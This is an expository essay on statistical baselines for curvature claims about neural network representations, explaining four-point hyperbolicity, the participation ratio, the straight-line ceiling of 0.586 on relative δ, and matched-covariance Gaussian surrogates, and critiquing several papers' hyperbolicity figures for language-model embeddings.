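# Null models and random baselines for curvature claims about learned representations

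## What a curvature claim says and what a baseline must rule out

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers with one for each of the layer's units. We can treat this vector as a point in a space with one axis per unit, often several thousand in all. Researchers collect these points for many inputs and study the shape they form. Some draw conclusions about curvature, such as that the vectors inside a language model lie as if in hyperbolic space, or that a sentence traces a straighter path in a model's middle layers than in its other layers.

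Each such conclusion rests on a number that is hard to interpret alone. *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites hyperbolicity values of about 0.08 to 0.12 for the token embeddings of several language models (the vectors that represent words and pieces of words) as compelling evidence of hyperbolic structure. *Modeling Multi-Dimensional Cognitive States in Large Language Models under Cognitive Crowding* (2026) cites a relative value of about 1% for texts on four political and economic subjects as strong evidence that human cognitive states are hierarchical. Both values look low because the statistic used, four-point hyperbolicity, is zero for a perfect tree. However, we can't tell whether 0.1 is unusually low without computing the same statistic on a comparable set of random points.

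### The point cloud and its spread

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) represents the data as a matrix with P rows, one per input, and Q columns, one per unit. Each row is a point, and the rows together form the point cloud. Studies choose the rows differently. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats the tokens of a single prompt at a single layer as one cloud, whereas *HELM* (He, Anand and colleagues, 2025) draws token embeddings from 1,000 samples of text. Clouds of forty and ten thousand tokens need different baselines, even if both come from the same model.

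Many curvature statistics use only the distances between points. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* (2021) describes the table of all pairwise distances as a summary that abstracts from the roles of individual neurons. Rotating all the points together changes their coordinates but not the distances in this table.

The spread of the cloud affects the distances, and the covariance matrix describes that spread. For every pair of units, it records how much the two vary together across inputs. Its eigenvectors, the principal components, are perpendicular directions through the cloud, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along one of them. If the eigenvalues are all equal, the cloud is round. Anisotropy is unequal spread across directions. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) uses a simple measure of it, the largest eigenvalue's share of the total variance.

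The participation ratio (PR) turns the same eigenvalues into an effective number of dimensions:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If three directions have variances 4, 4 and 4, the sum is 12, the sum of squares is 48, and the participation ratio (PR) is 12²/48 = 3. If the same total variance is split 10, 1 and 1, the largest share rises from 33% to 83%, and PR falls to 144/102, about 1.4. The cloud still occupies three dimensions, but most of its variance is along one of them.

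PR doesn't measure which directions carry the variance or whether the cloud bends. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) shows that a popular anisotropy score, IsoScore\*, depends on the eigenvalues only through this same ratio, so two clouds with equal eigenvalues get the same score even if their variance lies in different directions. Points spaced evenly around a circle have two equal eigenvalues and a PR of 2, as does a round blob in the plane, although a single coordinate (the angle) is enough to locate a point on the circle. The number of coordinates needed, here 1, is the intrinsic dimension.

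PR is useful for baselines because it is related to how much the distances between points vary. Suppose the cloud is Gaussian, meaning that the points follow a bell curve along every direction. The difference between two independent points then has variance 2λ along each principal component, so their squared distance has mean 2Σλ and variance 8Σλ². Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives √(2/PR). With a PR of 1.4, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. With a PR of 1,000, it is about 4.5% of the mean, so nearly all pairs of points are about equally far apart.

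### Four things called curvature

Intrinsic curvature is curvature that can be detected by measuring lengths and angles within a surface. For a surface in ordinary space, it equals the product of the two principal curvatures, the greatest and least bending at a point. A sphere of radius r bends by 1/r in every direction, so its intrinsic curvature is positive and equal to 1/r². A saddle bends up one way and down the other, so its intrinsic curvature is negative. Hyperbolic space has the same negative curvature everywhere. Its volume grows exponentially with distance from any centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth, which is why people infer hierarchy from hyperbolic geometry.

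Extrinsic curvature is bending within the surrounding space, and a surface can have it without having intrinsic curvature. For example, a flat sheet of paper rolled into half a cylinder of radius 5 cm has a curvature of 1/5 per centimetre around the cylinder and zero along it, so the product is zero. A triangle drawn on the paper keeps its side lengths and angles, so measurements made within the paper can't reveal the bend. But the two straight edges, still 15.7 cm apart along the paper, are now only 10 cm apart through the air.

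Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, make the same point about hidden layers with a plane and a Swiss roll. The two come out as very different under standard methods for comparing networks, although every distance and angle along the surface agrees. Conversely, surfaces can look almost alike from outside but have different geometry within. This matters for measurement because most statistics on activations use the straight-line distance between vectors, the 10 cm. Recovering the 15.7 cm requires enough points to step along the sheet from neighbour to neighbour. A more direct method is to fit a smooth model to the data and differentiate it, as *Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows* (2025) does for recorded brain activity, but then the answer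 depends on the fit.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) gives a clear example of purely extrinsic curvature. It studies how a language model counts the characters in a line of text to determine when to break the line. The counts lie along a one-dimensional curve that ripples through several dimensions of the activation space, which keeps different counts distinguishable without using many dimensions. However much a curve ripples, it has no intrinsic curvature, because only length can be measured from within it. When extrinsic curvature decreases from layer to layer, people usually infer untangling, meaning that the network has rearranged its inputs so that a flat boundary can separate one category from another. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) highlights this theme in work on perception.

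A third usage, trajectory curvature, is the angle between successive steps as a model's representation moves from token to token through a text. People infer from a straight path that prediction is easy, because one can guess the next point by extending the line. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this link by showing that curvature over the recent context predicts how uncertain the model is about the next token, most strongly in the middle layers. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) infers from the straightening of 600 text sequences in Gemma-2-27B that the network untangles the input manifold into a flatter geometry. But straight paths don't show that the surface containing them is flat, since a curved surface such as a cylinder also contains straight lines.

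Curvature can also be computed on a graph, built by connecting each point to its nearest neighbours. Ollivier–Ricci curvature gives each edge a value, as *Ollivier-Ricci curvature of regular graphs* (2024) sets out. People infer tightly knit groups from positive values and branching from negative ones. He et al. reason in this way about Ricci curvature, which they describe as a measure of how strongly or loosely connected a region is. Most of the token embeddings they examined had negative values, which they take to suggest hierarchical token structures.

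Evidence about one of these curvatures does not apply to the others. For example, we can't infer whether embeddings are hyperbolic from whether a trajectory is straight or rippling.

### What a null model keeps and what it destroys

A null model is a procedure for generating data that keep chosen properties of the real data but lack the property being tested. Each generated dataset is called a surrogate, and the researcher measures it exactly as they measure the real data. The practice is well established in neuroscience. Váša and Mišić (2022), in *Null models in network neuroscience*, describe a range from liberal null models, which control few properties, to conservative ones, which reproduce many. A difference between the real data and a conservative null is harder to obtain but is stronger evidence, because it rules out more alternative explanations.

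Even a plain shuffle involves choosing which properties of the data to keep. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* needed surrogates for brain recordings in which the neurons varied together and each neuron's activity changed smoothly over time. Shuffling across time points kept the dimensionality of the data but lost the smoothness, and shuffling across task conditions did the reverse. Either property could have produced the stability under study, because each limits how fast a representation can change, and neither shuffle controlled for both. The shuffled text in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* keeps the distribution of tokens but destroys the meaning, so it can show that word order matters to straightening but not which feature of ordered text is responsible.

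For curvature, a null model has to reproduce three things that yield apparent structure without any curved surface.

**Dimension.** By the formula above, all pairs of points in a round cloud with a PR of 1,000 are nearly the same distance apart, which is enough to make four-point hyperbolicity small. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech in people* raises the general concern, when discussing rotating patterns in neural activity, that an experimenter can find many kinds of structure by chance in sufficiently high-dimensional data. It addresses this by building surrogates with the same means and correlations as the recordings and counting only structure that goes beyond what the surrogates show.

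**Anisotropy.** In a layer with 4,000 units and a participation ratio (PR) of 5, the standard deviation of squared distances is about 63% of their mean, as in a round five-dimensional cloud. A random cloud with equal variance in 4,000 directions is the wrong baseline for this layer because its squared distances vary much less.

**Sample size.** Few points give a distorted picture of the cloud they come from. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the PR that one measures on P inputs and Q units:

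1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true)

The rule assumes centred data, rows and columns of uniform length, and large values of all three quantities. With a true PR of 100, 100 inputs and 1,000 units, the measured value is about 48. Noise, by contrast, raises the measured PR. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that when each point is an average over a limited number of contexts, estimation error adds roughly the same amount to every eigenvalue. Adding 2 to each of the variances in the earlier example (10, 1 and 1) raises PR from 1.4 to 2. The variance behind this error differed by a factor of 700 across the study's training runs, so even a comparison between two models can reflect the noise. Surrogates should therefore have the same number of points as the real cloud and, where possible, the same noise.

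A null model may match all three and still fail to rule out two rival explanations, clusters and outliers. Both are hard to rule out because they are real features of the data. Suppose the cloud consists of ten separate round blobs. *Ollivier-Ricci Curvature of Riemannian Manifolds and Directed Graphs* (2026) associates positive graph curvature with highly connected clusters, so the edges inside the blobs will look positively curved even though the data contain no sphere. A single Gaussian cloud with the same covariance merges the blobs into one, and the real data will differ from it because they are clustered.

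One outlier can have as large an effect. If 1,000 points have variance 1 in each of 100 directions, a typical point lies 10 units from the centre. Moving one point out to 300 units raises the largest eigenvalue from 1 to about 91 and lowers PR from 100 to roughly 4. Relative hyperbolicity, which divides by the largest distance in the set, also falls steeply, so the cloud appears more tree-like even though the other 999 points have not moved. A Gaussian surrogate with matched covariance would spread the extra variance over all 1,000 points, so it too would differ from the data for a reason unrelated to curvature.

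### Three questions that need different comparisons

The weakest thing a baseline can establish is that the data differ from noise. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) follows a word's vector from layer to layer and compares the path with 1,000 synthetic paths per word, built from random unit vectors. The real paths had more flat and sharp angles and were longer relative to the straight line between their ends, which the paper offers as exploratory evidence of curvature. The comparison rules out that a network's steps point in independent random directions, which was already implausible. Steps that favour a few directions would tend to produce more flat and sharp angles than random unit vectors, which favour none, even in a flat space. Anisotropy alone might therefore account for part of the result.

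Testing whether a value differs from what the architecture gives before training requires an untrained network of the same design, with randomly initialised weights and the same inputs. Yang and colleagues ran a small control like this, with one architecture, one initialisation and two kinds of prompt. They rightly conclude only that it is initial evidence that their measurements depend on learned weights as well as on architecture. Such a difference shows that training changed the value, but not that it produced curvature, since merely stretching a flat cloud of points along one axis would lower its PR and alter the statistics that depend on relative distances. An untrained network with nonlinear layers also bends its inputs, so a representation can be curved without training.

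Showing that a representation is curved requires comparing it with flat data that share its other properties, including clusters and outliers. *Efficient Identification of Assembly Neurons within Massively Parallel Spike Trains* explains why this kind of comparison is difficult in the search for groups of neurons that fire together. If the null hypothesis is too narrow, a significant result may come from an unrelated property that the null should have included. In principle, the null must include every process that lacks the property of interest, and the data must be distinguishable from the one that best imitates it. In practice, there are too many such processes, and some are almost indistinguishable from processes that have the property. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* sensibly recommends testing a new model against its strongest rival instead of a weak null. For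 a claim of hyperbolic geometry, the rival might be a flat model with the same number of adjustable parameters, or a set of clusters with no hierarchy.

The measurement also needs a positive control, which is a test on synthetic points from a surface of known curvature, with the same number of points and the same noise as the real data and a similar PR. If the method gives the same value for a hyperbolic surface as for a flat Gaussian cloud, agreement between the real data and a flat baseline is not evidence of flatness.

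## Why point clouds with no hierarchy can look tree-like

Most claims that a network's vectors are hyperbolic rely on four-point hyperbolicity, δ, which is zero for a tree. Because of how δ is defined, random points in a flat space can also have a δ close to zero.

### Four points and three sums

Take four points, a, b, c and d. There are three ways to split them into two pairs, and each split gives a sum of two distances:

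ab + cd, ac + bd, ad + bc

δ is half the difference between the largest sum and the middle one.

In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. Suppose a and b are attached to one junction and c and d to another, each by a branch of length 1, and the junctions are 2 apart. Then the distances ab and cd are both 2 and the other four are 4, so the sums are 4, 8 and 8. The two larger sums are equal because both include the distance between the junctions twice. By contrast, the corners of a square with sides of length 1 have sums of 2, 2 and 2√2, so δ is 0.414.

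Now suppose that all four points are 1 apart. Every sum is 2, so δ is zero. This is correct, because the tips of a star with arms of length ½ are exactly these distances apart, and a star is a tree. But this tree has no levels or groups. *Bridging Arbitrary and Tree Metrics via Differentiable Gromov Hyperbolicity* (Houedry, Courty and colleagues, 2025) states that a finite set of points fits exactly into a tree if and only if δ is zero. One of its examples is a five-node graph in which every node is one step from every other. So δ can't distinguish a rich hierarchy from points with no particular relation to one another.

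Many papers write the same definition with Gromov products. The product of a and b at a base point w is half of (aw + bw − ab). In a tree, this is the distance from w to the point where the paths to a and b separate. δ is then the smallest number for which the product of a and c is always at least the smaller of the other two products (a with b, b with c) minus δ. Rearranging this inequality gives the definition with three sums.

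*Uncovering Hierarchical Structure in LLM Embeddings with δ-Hyperbolicity, Ultrametricity, and Neighbor Joining* (Chourasia, Ali and Patterson, 2025) measures the embeddings of four protein models, but its printed algorithm reverses the order of subtraction used to compute δ. Applied to the tree above with d as the base point, the algorithm returns 2 for one ordering of the remaining points, although the true δ is zero. It returns 0 for four equidistant points, which are the leaves of a star, so as printed it gives a better score to a star than to a tree with real branches.

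To describe a whole cloud, researchers need to combine the δ values of many quadruples and remove the effect of scale. The usual measure is relative hyperbolicity, δ_rel, which is twice the largest δ divided by the diameter (the largest distance in the set). Another is 2δ_avg/D_avg, twice the average δ divided by the average distance. The two can differ several-fold on the same data.

### Nearly equal distances

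In a high-dimensional cloud, most pairs of points are about equally far apart, so their distances are close to those in a star-shaped tree. *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average* (2024) shows that for points drawn from a round Gaussian distribution, δ tends to zero as the number of dimensions grows and the typical distance is held fixed. Yet flat space as a whole has no finite δ, since larger squares have larger δ, and the triangles between the points stay fat, unlike the thin triangles of a tree. The four-point statistic does not detect this because it uses only the sampled points, not the space between them. The paper warns that a small δ in such data might lead someone to conclude wrongly that the points come from a hyperbolic space.

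We can work out how small δ should be for a Gaussian cloud with a large participation ratio (PR). The squared distances have a relative spread of √(2/PR). The relative spread of the distances themselves is about half that, because a 2% change in a squared distance is about a 1% change in the distance. The standard deviation of a distance, σ, is therefore about 0.71/√PR times the average distance.

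Of the six distances among four points, those that share a point are correlated. For example, ab and ac both tend to be long if a is far from the centre. Along a principal component with variance λ, each squared difference has variance 8λ², and two that share a point have covariance 2λ², so their correlation is 1/4. Distances with no point in common, such as ab and cd, are uncorrelated.

Each of the three sums therefore has variance 2σ². Any two of them, say ab + cd and ac + bd, involve four pairs of distances that share a point, and each pair contributes σ²/4, so the covariance of the sums is σ². It follows that the difference between two sums has variance 2σ² + 2σ² − 2σ² = 2σ², exactly as if the sums were independent with standard deviation σ. Among three independent standard normal values, the largest exceeds the middle one by 0.85 on average. Twice the average δ is therefore 0.85σ, and

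2δ_avg/D_avg ≈ 0.85 × 0.71/√PR ≈ 0.60/√PR

This is about 0.009 for a round cloud in 4,096 dimensions and about 0.13 for a cloud with a participation ratio (PR) of 20. Neither cloud contains a hierarchy or a curved surface.

The PR in this formula is the PR of the distribution, not of the sample. The measured PR of forty tokens can't exceed 39, so using it would give a predicted value of at least 0.096, even if the true PR were in the thousands and the true value were below 0.02.

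The sums also stay close together because each one contains every point exactly once. If one point is 5 units farther from all the others, all three sums rise by 5 and δ doesn't change. Only the part of each distance that is specific to its pair affects δ, and this part shrinks relative to the whole distance as dimensions are added.

The same effect can give a low δ_rel to a shape that is as far from a tree as flat geometry allows. An example is a unit square whose corners are each moved a distance of 2 in their own random directions through many extra dimensions. Random directions in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, so each squared distance between corners grows by about 4 + 4 = 8. The sides grow from 1 to 3 and the diagonals from 1.41 to 3.16, so δ_rel falls from 0.59 to 0.10. Projecting onto the original plane would still recover the square, but δ_rel is now in the range that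 several papers take as evidence of hierarchy.

### Average and worst case

The worst-case δ grows with the number of quadruples examined. In a Gaussian cloud with a large PR, the gap between the top two sums averages 0.85σ, but the largest gap is about 4σ among 1,000 independent quadruples and about 5.9σ among a million. For a PR of 4,096, these values are 0.009, 0.044 and 0.065 times the average distance. Someone who compares an average from one paper with a maximum from another could find a fivefold difference between identical clouds.

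Searching every quadruple is rarely practical, since 1,000 points contain about 41 billion of them. Houedry and colleagues sample subsets instead and caution that random batches can miss rare quadruples and underestimate the maximum. A common shortcut is to fix one base point and search only the quadruples that contain it. This can also underestimate the maximum, but by no more than a factor of two.

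Because δ is a worst-case statistic, a single edge can change it in a graph. A chain of 40 nodes is a tree, with δ equal to zero. Joining its ends makes a ring of 40 steps, on which four evenly spaced nodes have sides of 10 and diagonals of 20. The sums are 20, 20 and 40, so δ is 10 and δ_rel jumps from 0 to 1. *On the Hyperbolicity of Small-World and Tree-Like Random Graphs* (2012) similarly concludes from its theorems about randomly rewired trees that δ can be quite sensitive to noise, and that the usual definition may suit continuous curved surfaces better than discrete graphs. Noise can therefore raise δ in a graph by adding an edge, or lower it in a point cloud when the noise is independent across many dimensions.

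Averages avoid this sensitivity to single quadruples, and some authors prefer them. *Poincaré Glove* (Țifrea, Bécigneul and Ganea, 2018) justifies hyperbolic word embeddings partly by the very low average δ of graphs built from how often words occur together. That δ was measured on the co-occurrence data, not on a trained network's vectors, so even a sound result wouldn't establish that such vectors are tree-like.

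### The ceiling for straight-line distances

For straight-line distances, δ_rel can't exceed 0.586, whatever the dimension or the arrangement of the points, although papers usually present it as a number between 0 and 1. The bound follows from two inequalities.

Let p and q be the two distances in the largest sum, and let M be the middle sum, so that 2δ = p + q − M. By the triangle inequality, p is at most the length of the detour between its endpoints through either of the other two points. The two detours together use the four remaining distances, which make up the two smaller sums, so 2p is at most 2M. Hence M is at least p, and by the same argument at least q. The first limit, which holds for any metric, is therefore that 2δ is at most the shorter of p and q.

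Ptolemy's inequality gives a stronger limit in flat space. The product pq is at most the product of the two distances in the middle sum plus the product of the two in the smallest sum. Each of these pairs adds up to M or less, so each product is at most M²/4. Therefore pq ≤ M²/2, and M is at least √(2pq).

Now let p be the longer of the two, and write q = tp, with t between 0 and 1. Dividing both limits by p gives

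2δ/p ≤ t and 2δ/p ≤ 1 + t − √(2t)

If t is ½ or less, the inequality on the left keeps the ratio at or below 0.5. For t between ½ and 1, the expression on the right increases, reaching 2 − √2 (about 0.586) at t = 1. Since p can't exceed the diameter, δ_rel is at most 2 − √2, which a square attains.

δ_rel can be higher for distances measured along a surface or a network, because these distances need not satisfy Ptolemy's inequality. The table gives δ_rel for some simple sets of four points.

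| Four points | Distance | δ_rel |
|---|---|---|
| Ends of a tree's branches | along the branches | 0 |
| Equidistant points | any | 0 |
| Corners of a square | straight line | 0.586 |
| Corners of a square street grid | along the streets | 1 |
| Evenly spaced points on a sphere's equator | straight line | 0.586 |
| Evenly spaced points on a sphere's equator | along the surface | 1 |

The street grid matches an example from Houedry and colleagues, who give δ = 5 for a six-by-six grid of nodes with diameter 10, so 2δ/diameter is 1. The grid is flat, so a value near 1 doesn't indicate positive curvature. For the same four points on the equator, the value is 0.586 or 1, depending only on how we measure the distances between them.

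### One distant point

Without an outlier, the earlier cloud of 1,000 points with variance 1 in each of 100 directions has an average distance between points of about 14.1, with a standard deviation of 1, and a largest distance of about 19. The largest gap between the top two sums over a million quadruples is about 5.9, so δ_rel is about 5.9/19, or 0.31.

Moving one point to 300 units from the centre raises the diameter to about 300 but hardly changes the largest gap, so δ_rel falls to about 0.02. A large fall is guaranteed for any such cloud. By the triangle inequality, the gap for a quadruple is at most the smaller of the two distances in its largest sum. A quadruple can contain the outlier only once, so at least one of those distances joins two ordinary points and is at most 19. Therefore 2δ is at most 19, and δ_rel can't exceed about 0.06.

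The average version, 2δ_avg/D_avg, changes much less. The outlier is in only 0.2% of the pairs, so it raises the average distance by about 4% and lowers the ratio by roughly the same amount. If the two statistics disagree by a lot, a few points may be responsible for the low δ_rel.

### Image features on a scale from 0 to 1

Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings*, introduced the measurement that most later papers follow. They computed straight-line distances between the feature vectors that three image classifiers (Inception v3, ResNet34 and VGG19) produce for four image collections, and averaged δ_rel over ten samples of 1,000 images. The results ranged from 0.17 to 0.26. Because these values are much closer to 0 than to 1, they concluded that the image datasets are highly hyperbolic and that visual tasks can benefit from hyperbolic representations.

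Their reference values are 0 for a tree, 0.18 for the hyperbolic plane and 0.97 for a sphere. These seem to support this reading, but the sphere's value is not comparable with those of the image features. The features were measured with straight-line distances, which cannot give a value as high as 0.97, so the sphere must have been measured along its surface. The features' values of 0.17 to 0.26 are 29% to 44% of the maximum for straight-line distances. The comparison still needs a flat cloud with the same spread as the features, measured in the same way.

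The hyperbolic reference value also depends on how much of the plane one samples. The whole plane has infinite diameter, so its δ_rel is zero. To get a nonzero value, Khrulkov and colleagues cut off the points nearest the edge of the disc that represents the plane. The remaining region has a diameter of about 12.2 and a δ of 0.88, which gives a δ_rel of 0.144. A smaller region would have a higher δ_rel, and a very small one would behave almost like flat space.

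They then use 0.144 to choose the curvature of a hyperbolic space for a dataset, with the formula c = (0.144/δ_rel)², where a larger c means stronger negative curvature. For δ_rel = 0.25, c is about 0.33. The formula returns a positive c for any data with a δ_rel above zero, including a flat Gaussian cloud. Adding dimensions to that cloud lowers its δ_rel and so raises c. The formula may still be useful for setting a parameter, since one can check whether the resulting model performs well, but c doesn't measure the data's curvature.

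A δ_rel of about 0.2 also does not guarantee that a tree fits the data. Houedry and colleagues quote a theorem of Mikhael Gromov, who introduced δ, that n points can be fitted to a tree with an error of at most 2δ × log₂(n − 2) in any distance. For 1,000 points the logarithm is about 10, so a δ_rel of 0.17 gives a bound of about 1.7 times the diameter, which is too loose to be useful. The actual error may be far smaller, but finding it requires fitting a tree.

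Later work has kept the scale. For example, *Learning Structured Representations with Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2024) repeats the formula and describes the result as normalised to the range 0 to 1.

### Token embeddings and hidden states

Menglin Yang, Ram Samarth B B and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, apply the same formula to language models. They treat the token embeddings of each prompt as one point cloud, use straight-line distances, and average δ_rel over the prompts in four collections of mathematics problems. The averages for four models range from 0.06 for LLaMA3-8B to 0.12 for Gemma-7B. Yang and colleagues conclude that the embeddings have a strong tree-like structure. They use this to motivate a method for fine-tuning models in hyperbolic space, which they report improves accuracy.

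Their reference spaces are a sphere (0.99), a random graph (0.62), the PubMed citation network (0.40), and a tree and a scale-free graph (both 0.00). According to their appendix, they measured distances on the sphere along its surface and distances on the graphs along shortest paths. None of the references is a flat cloud with straight-line distances. They say that values near 1 indicate a flat structure, but no set of points in a flat space can score above 0.586 with the distance they use for the embeddings.

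A flat cloud could produce δ_rel values as low as theirs. According to the appendix, each value is the maximum over 1,000 quadruples. For that many quadruples, a Gaussian cloud gives a maximum of about 2.8/√PR, so values from 0.06 to 0.12 correspond to a PR of roughly 500 to 2,000. A PR of that size is possible, since these models' embeddings have between 3,072 and 5,120 units, but it would have to be measured. If the PR were much lower, the reported values would be smaller than those of a Gaussian cloud with the same PR.

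The second argument for hierarchy is that common words lie nearer the origin than specific ones. In LLaMA3-8B, the average vector length is 0.353 for words such as "to" and "is", 0.456 for words such as "how" and "many", 0.499 for category words such as "animal" and "fruit", and 0.569 for instances such as "dog" and "banana". This ordering can occur with a low δ even if the words are unrelated. If four vectors have these lengths and are all at right angles to one another, no word is nearer in direction to its category than to anything else. Their three sums of distances are 1.333, 1.340 and 1.346, and δ_rel is only 0.007. Differences in length mostly cancel because each sum contains every point once, so the distances are close to those in a star with arms of different lengths.

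Menglin Yang and colleagues tested the method by using a small graph neural network to place five kinds of reference data, from trees to spheres, into a flat space. They found that δ for the resulting vectors rose with δ for the originals. This positive control suggests that the measurement can detect tree structure. But the test included no unstructured cloud in many dimensions, so it doesn't show how often the measurement would make data with no hierarchy look tree-like.

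Hidden states have a higher δ_rel than token embeddings. On two mathematics and three commonsense datasets, final-layer values range from 0.22 to 0.31 for the untuned Gemma-7B and from 0.16 to 0.17 for Gemma3-4B. An earlier workshop version, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2024), *Enhancing LLM Complex Reasoning Capability through Hyperbolic Geometry*, reports final-layer averages from 0.23 to 0.34 on the four mathematics collections. It suggests that the embeddings partly lose their hierarchy during processing. A fall in PR between the input and the final layer would also raise δ_rel, even if neither had any hierarchy.

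The workshop paper also links δ_rel to difficulty. Averaged over the models, the final-layer value rises from 0.27 on the easiest collection to 0.30 on the hardest, which the paper attributes to models preserving hierarchy less well on hard problems. However, the value for the token embeddings also rises, from 0.08 to 0.10. A model looks these embeddings up in a fixed table, so they can differ between datasets only because of which tokens the prompts contain and how many. Longer prompts, for example, contain more quadruples, so the worst case among them tends to be larger. The final-layer trend may therefore come partly from the text.

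### A relative value of 1%

*Modeling Multi-Dimensional Cognitive States in Large Language Models under Cognitive Crowding* reports the lowest figures, with a mean δ of about 0.015 and a relative δ of 1.0% to 1.1% in all four subject areas. Its dataset contains 6,514 Twitter posts, each labelled for emotion, thinking style, stance and intent. The paper argues that states with such a strong hierarchy overlap when a model has to represent them in flat space, and that this "cognitive crowding" explains why models rarely get all four labels right.

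It isn't clear what the 1% measures. The main text attributes the low δ to the labels, but the appendix attributes it to the semantic spaces of the discussions. The appendix defines the diameter as the largest geodesic (shortest-path) distance but doesn't specify the surface or graph that the paths follow. Its description of the analysis also doesn't name the model that turned posts into vectors or give the number of dimensions.

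The baseline depends on these details. With straight-line distances and the average δ, a flat Gaussian cloud with a PR of about 3,600 would also give a relative value of about 1%. With straight-line distances and the worst δ from 1,000 quadruples, the PR would have to be about 80,000. That is far more than the number of dimensions in ordinary text embeddings, so a Gaussian cloud would be a poor explanation. If the distances are hyperbolic, δ has a fixed upper limit, and points spread widely enough would score low whatever their arrangement. The code and data are public, so others can check which case applies. Until then, the 1% can't be compared with the values for images or token embeddings, and it doesn't establish that the posts form a hierarchy instead of a near-star.

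### Values above the ceiling

The largest set of measurements is the hyperbolicity atlas by Zhichao Yang and colleagues, a different group from Menglin Yang's. They computed 818,904 values from ten open-weight models, using prompts on mathematics, code, commonsense and truthfulness, and sampled 2,000 quadruples of tokens for each value. The median is about 0.995 throughout the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, while the medians in the final layers of the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters range from 0.405 to 0.694. The researchers interpret the high values as a sign that middle layers maintain many competing relations at once, and the later fall as compression towards a simpler, more tree-like structure.

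These values are impossible under the paper's stated formula and distance. The paper uses straight-line distances and divides δ, not 2δ, by the largest distance in the sampled set, which halves the maximum to 0.293. Every median in its tables exceeds this; the lowest is 0.310, for the embedding layer on truthfulness prompts. Even for distances that aren't straight-line, the triangle inequality limits the ratio to 0.5, and the middle-layer values are about twice that.

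If the printed formula were missing a factor of two, the ceiling would be 0.586. That is still well below 0.995 and below several of the final-layer medians, such as 0.676 for Qwen2.5-7B on code, so the problem would remain.

The differences between models raise the same difficulty. On code prompts, the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B has a final-layer median of 0.438, compared with 0.676 for the base model, and the authors infer that training on code made the representation of code more tree-like. They repeated the comparison on generated code after scaling every vector to the same length, and found a difference of 0.308. A difference that large is impossible if both values have to lie between 0 and 0.293.

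As a rough external comparison, Menglin Yang's workshop paper reports 0.23 to 0.26 for the final layer of LLaMA3-8B on mathematics prompts, which would be about 0.12 to 0.13 without the factor of two. The atlas gives 0.418, about three times that adjusted value, for the instruction-tuned version of the same model on its own mathematics prompts. The prompts and tuning differ, so the results needn't match exactly, but it is hard to attribute a gap that large to either difference.

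The atlas's small control with randomly initialised weights can't settle the matter, because an untrained network put through the same calculation would have the same problem. The paper doesn't link to any code, so readers can't tell from it which step departs from the description. The pattern across layers may reflect a real property of the hidden states, but it isn't yet evidence about δ_rel. Neither the levels nor the differences between models can serve as reference values until someone recomputes them from the hidden states and checks that the results stay below the ceiling.

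## Gaussian clouds with matched covariance

The low δ_rel values for image features and token embeddings still lack a flat baseline. Anyone who has the vectors can make one in a few lines of code, most simply by sampling a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the data. This cloud has no curved surface, hierarchy or clusters, so the data could have produced any δ_rel value found in the cloud without them.

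### Drawing the surrogates

1. Compute the mean μ of the N real points and their covariance matrix Σ.
2. Take the square root of Σ, which is the matrix with the same principal components as Σ but with √λ in place of each variance λ.
3. Draw a vector g of independent standard normal numbers, one per unit, and set x = μ + Σ^(1/2)g. The vectors g form a round cloud, and multiplying by Σ^(1/2) stretches it to the right variance along each principal component.
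4. Draw N such points and measure them exactly as the real data.
5. Repeat the last two steps many times to see how much the statistic varies by chance.

Researchers need to measure the surrogate vectors the same way as the real ones, matching every choice that affects the result. If they scaled the real vectors to unit length, they need to scale the surrogate vectors after drawing them. If the real value is the largest δ from 1,000 quadruples, the surrogate value should also be the largest from 1,000.

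The surrogates keep the mean and variance of every unit and the correlation between every pair of units, so they also keep the participation ratio (PR). They lose everything else, including some properties unrelated to curvature. For example, many networks apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A Gaussian surrogate of such a layer has negative values that the network could never produce.

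### Fewer points than dimensions

The procedure goes wrong when there are few points. N points lie in a flat subspace of at most N − 1 dimensions, so the estimated covariance has rank at most N − 1 and every surrogate point falls in that same subspace.

Suppose forty tokens are drawn from a spherical Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, where the average relative δ is about 0.009. Their estimated covariance has only 39 nonzero variances, all nearly equal, so surrogates drawn from it have an average relative δ of about 0.096. The tokens would look about ten times more tree-like than their baseline, even though they are also Gaussian.

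Fewer points than units can be enough. We can estimate how many are needed from Chun and colleagues' rule for the measured PR, leaving out its 1/Q term because the set of units is fixed. With 1,000 points and a true PR of 20, the estimated PR is 19.6, which is close enough even in a layer of 4,096 units. With a true PR of 1,000, the estimate is 500, and the surrogates' δ is about 40% too high.

One remedy is to estimate the covariance from a larger pool of inputs but draw only N points. Text is usually plentiful. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), for example, sampled real activations from a pool of 2 million tokens. But a pool of many prompts also includes the variation between prompts, so it can be wider than the cloud from any one prompt. Another remedy is to project the data onto a few dozen principal components, far fewer than N, and compare real and surrogate points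 only there. This works if the claimed structure lies in those components. A third is shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance with that of a round cloud. The researcher chooses how much to blend, so one should check that the drawn surrogates have the same measured PR as the real points.

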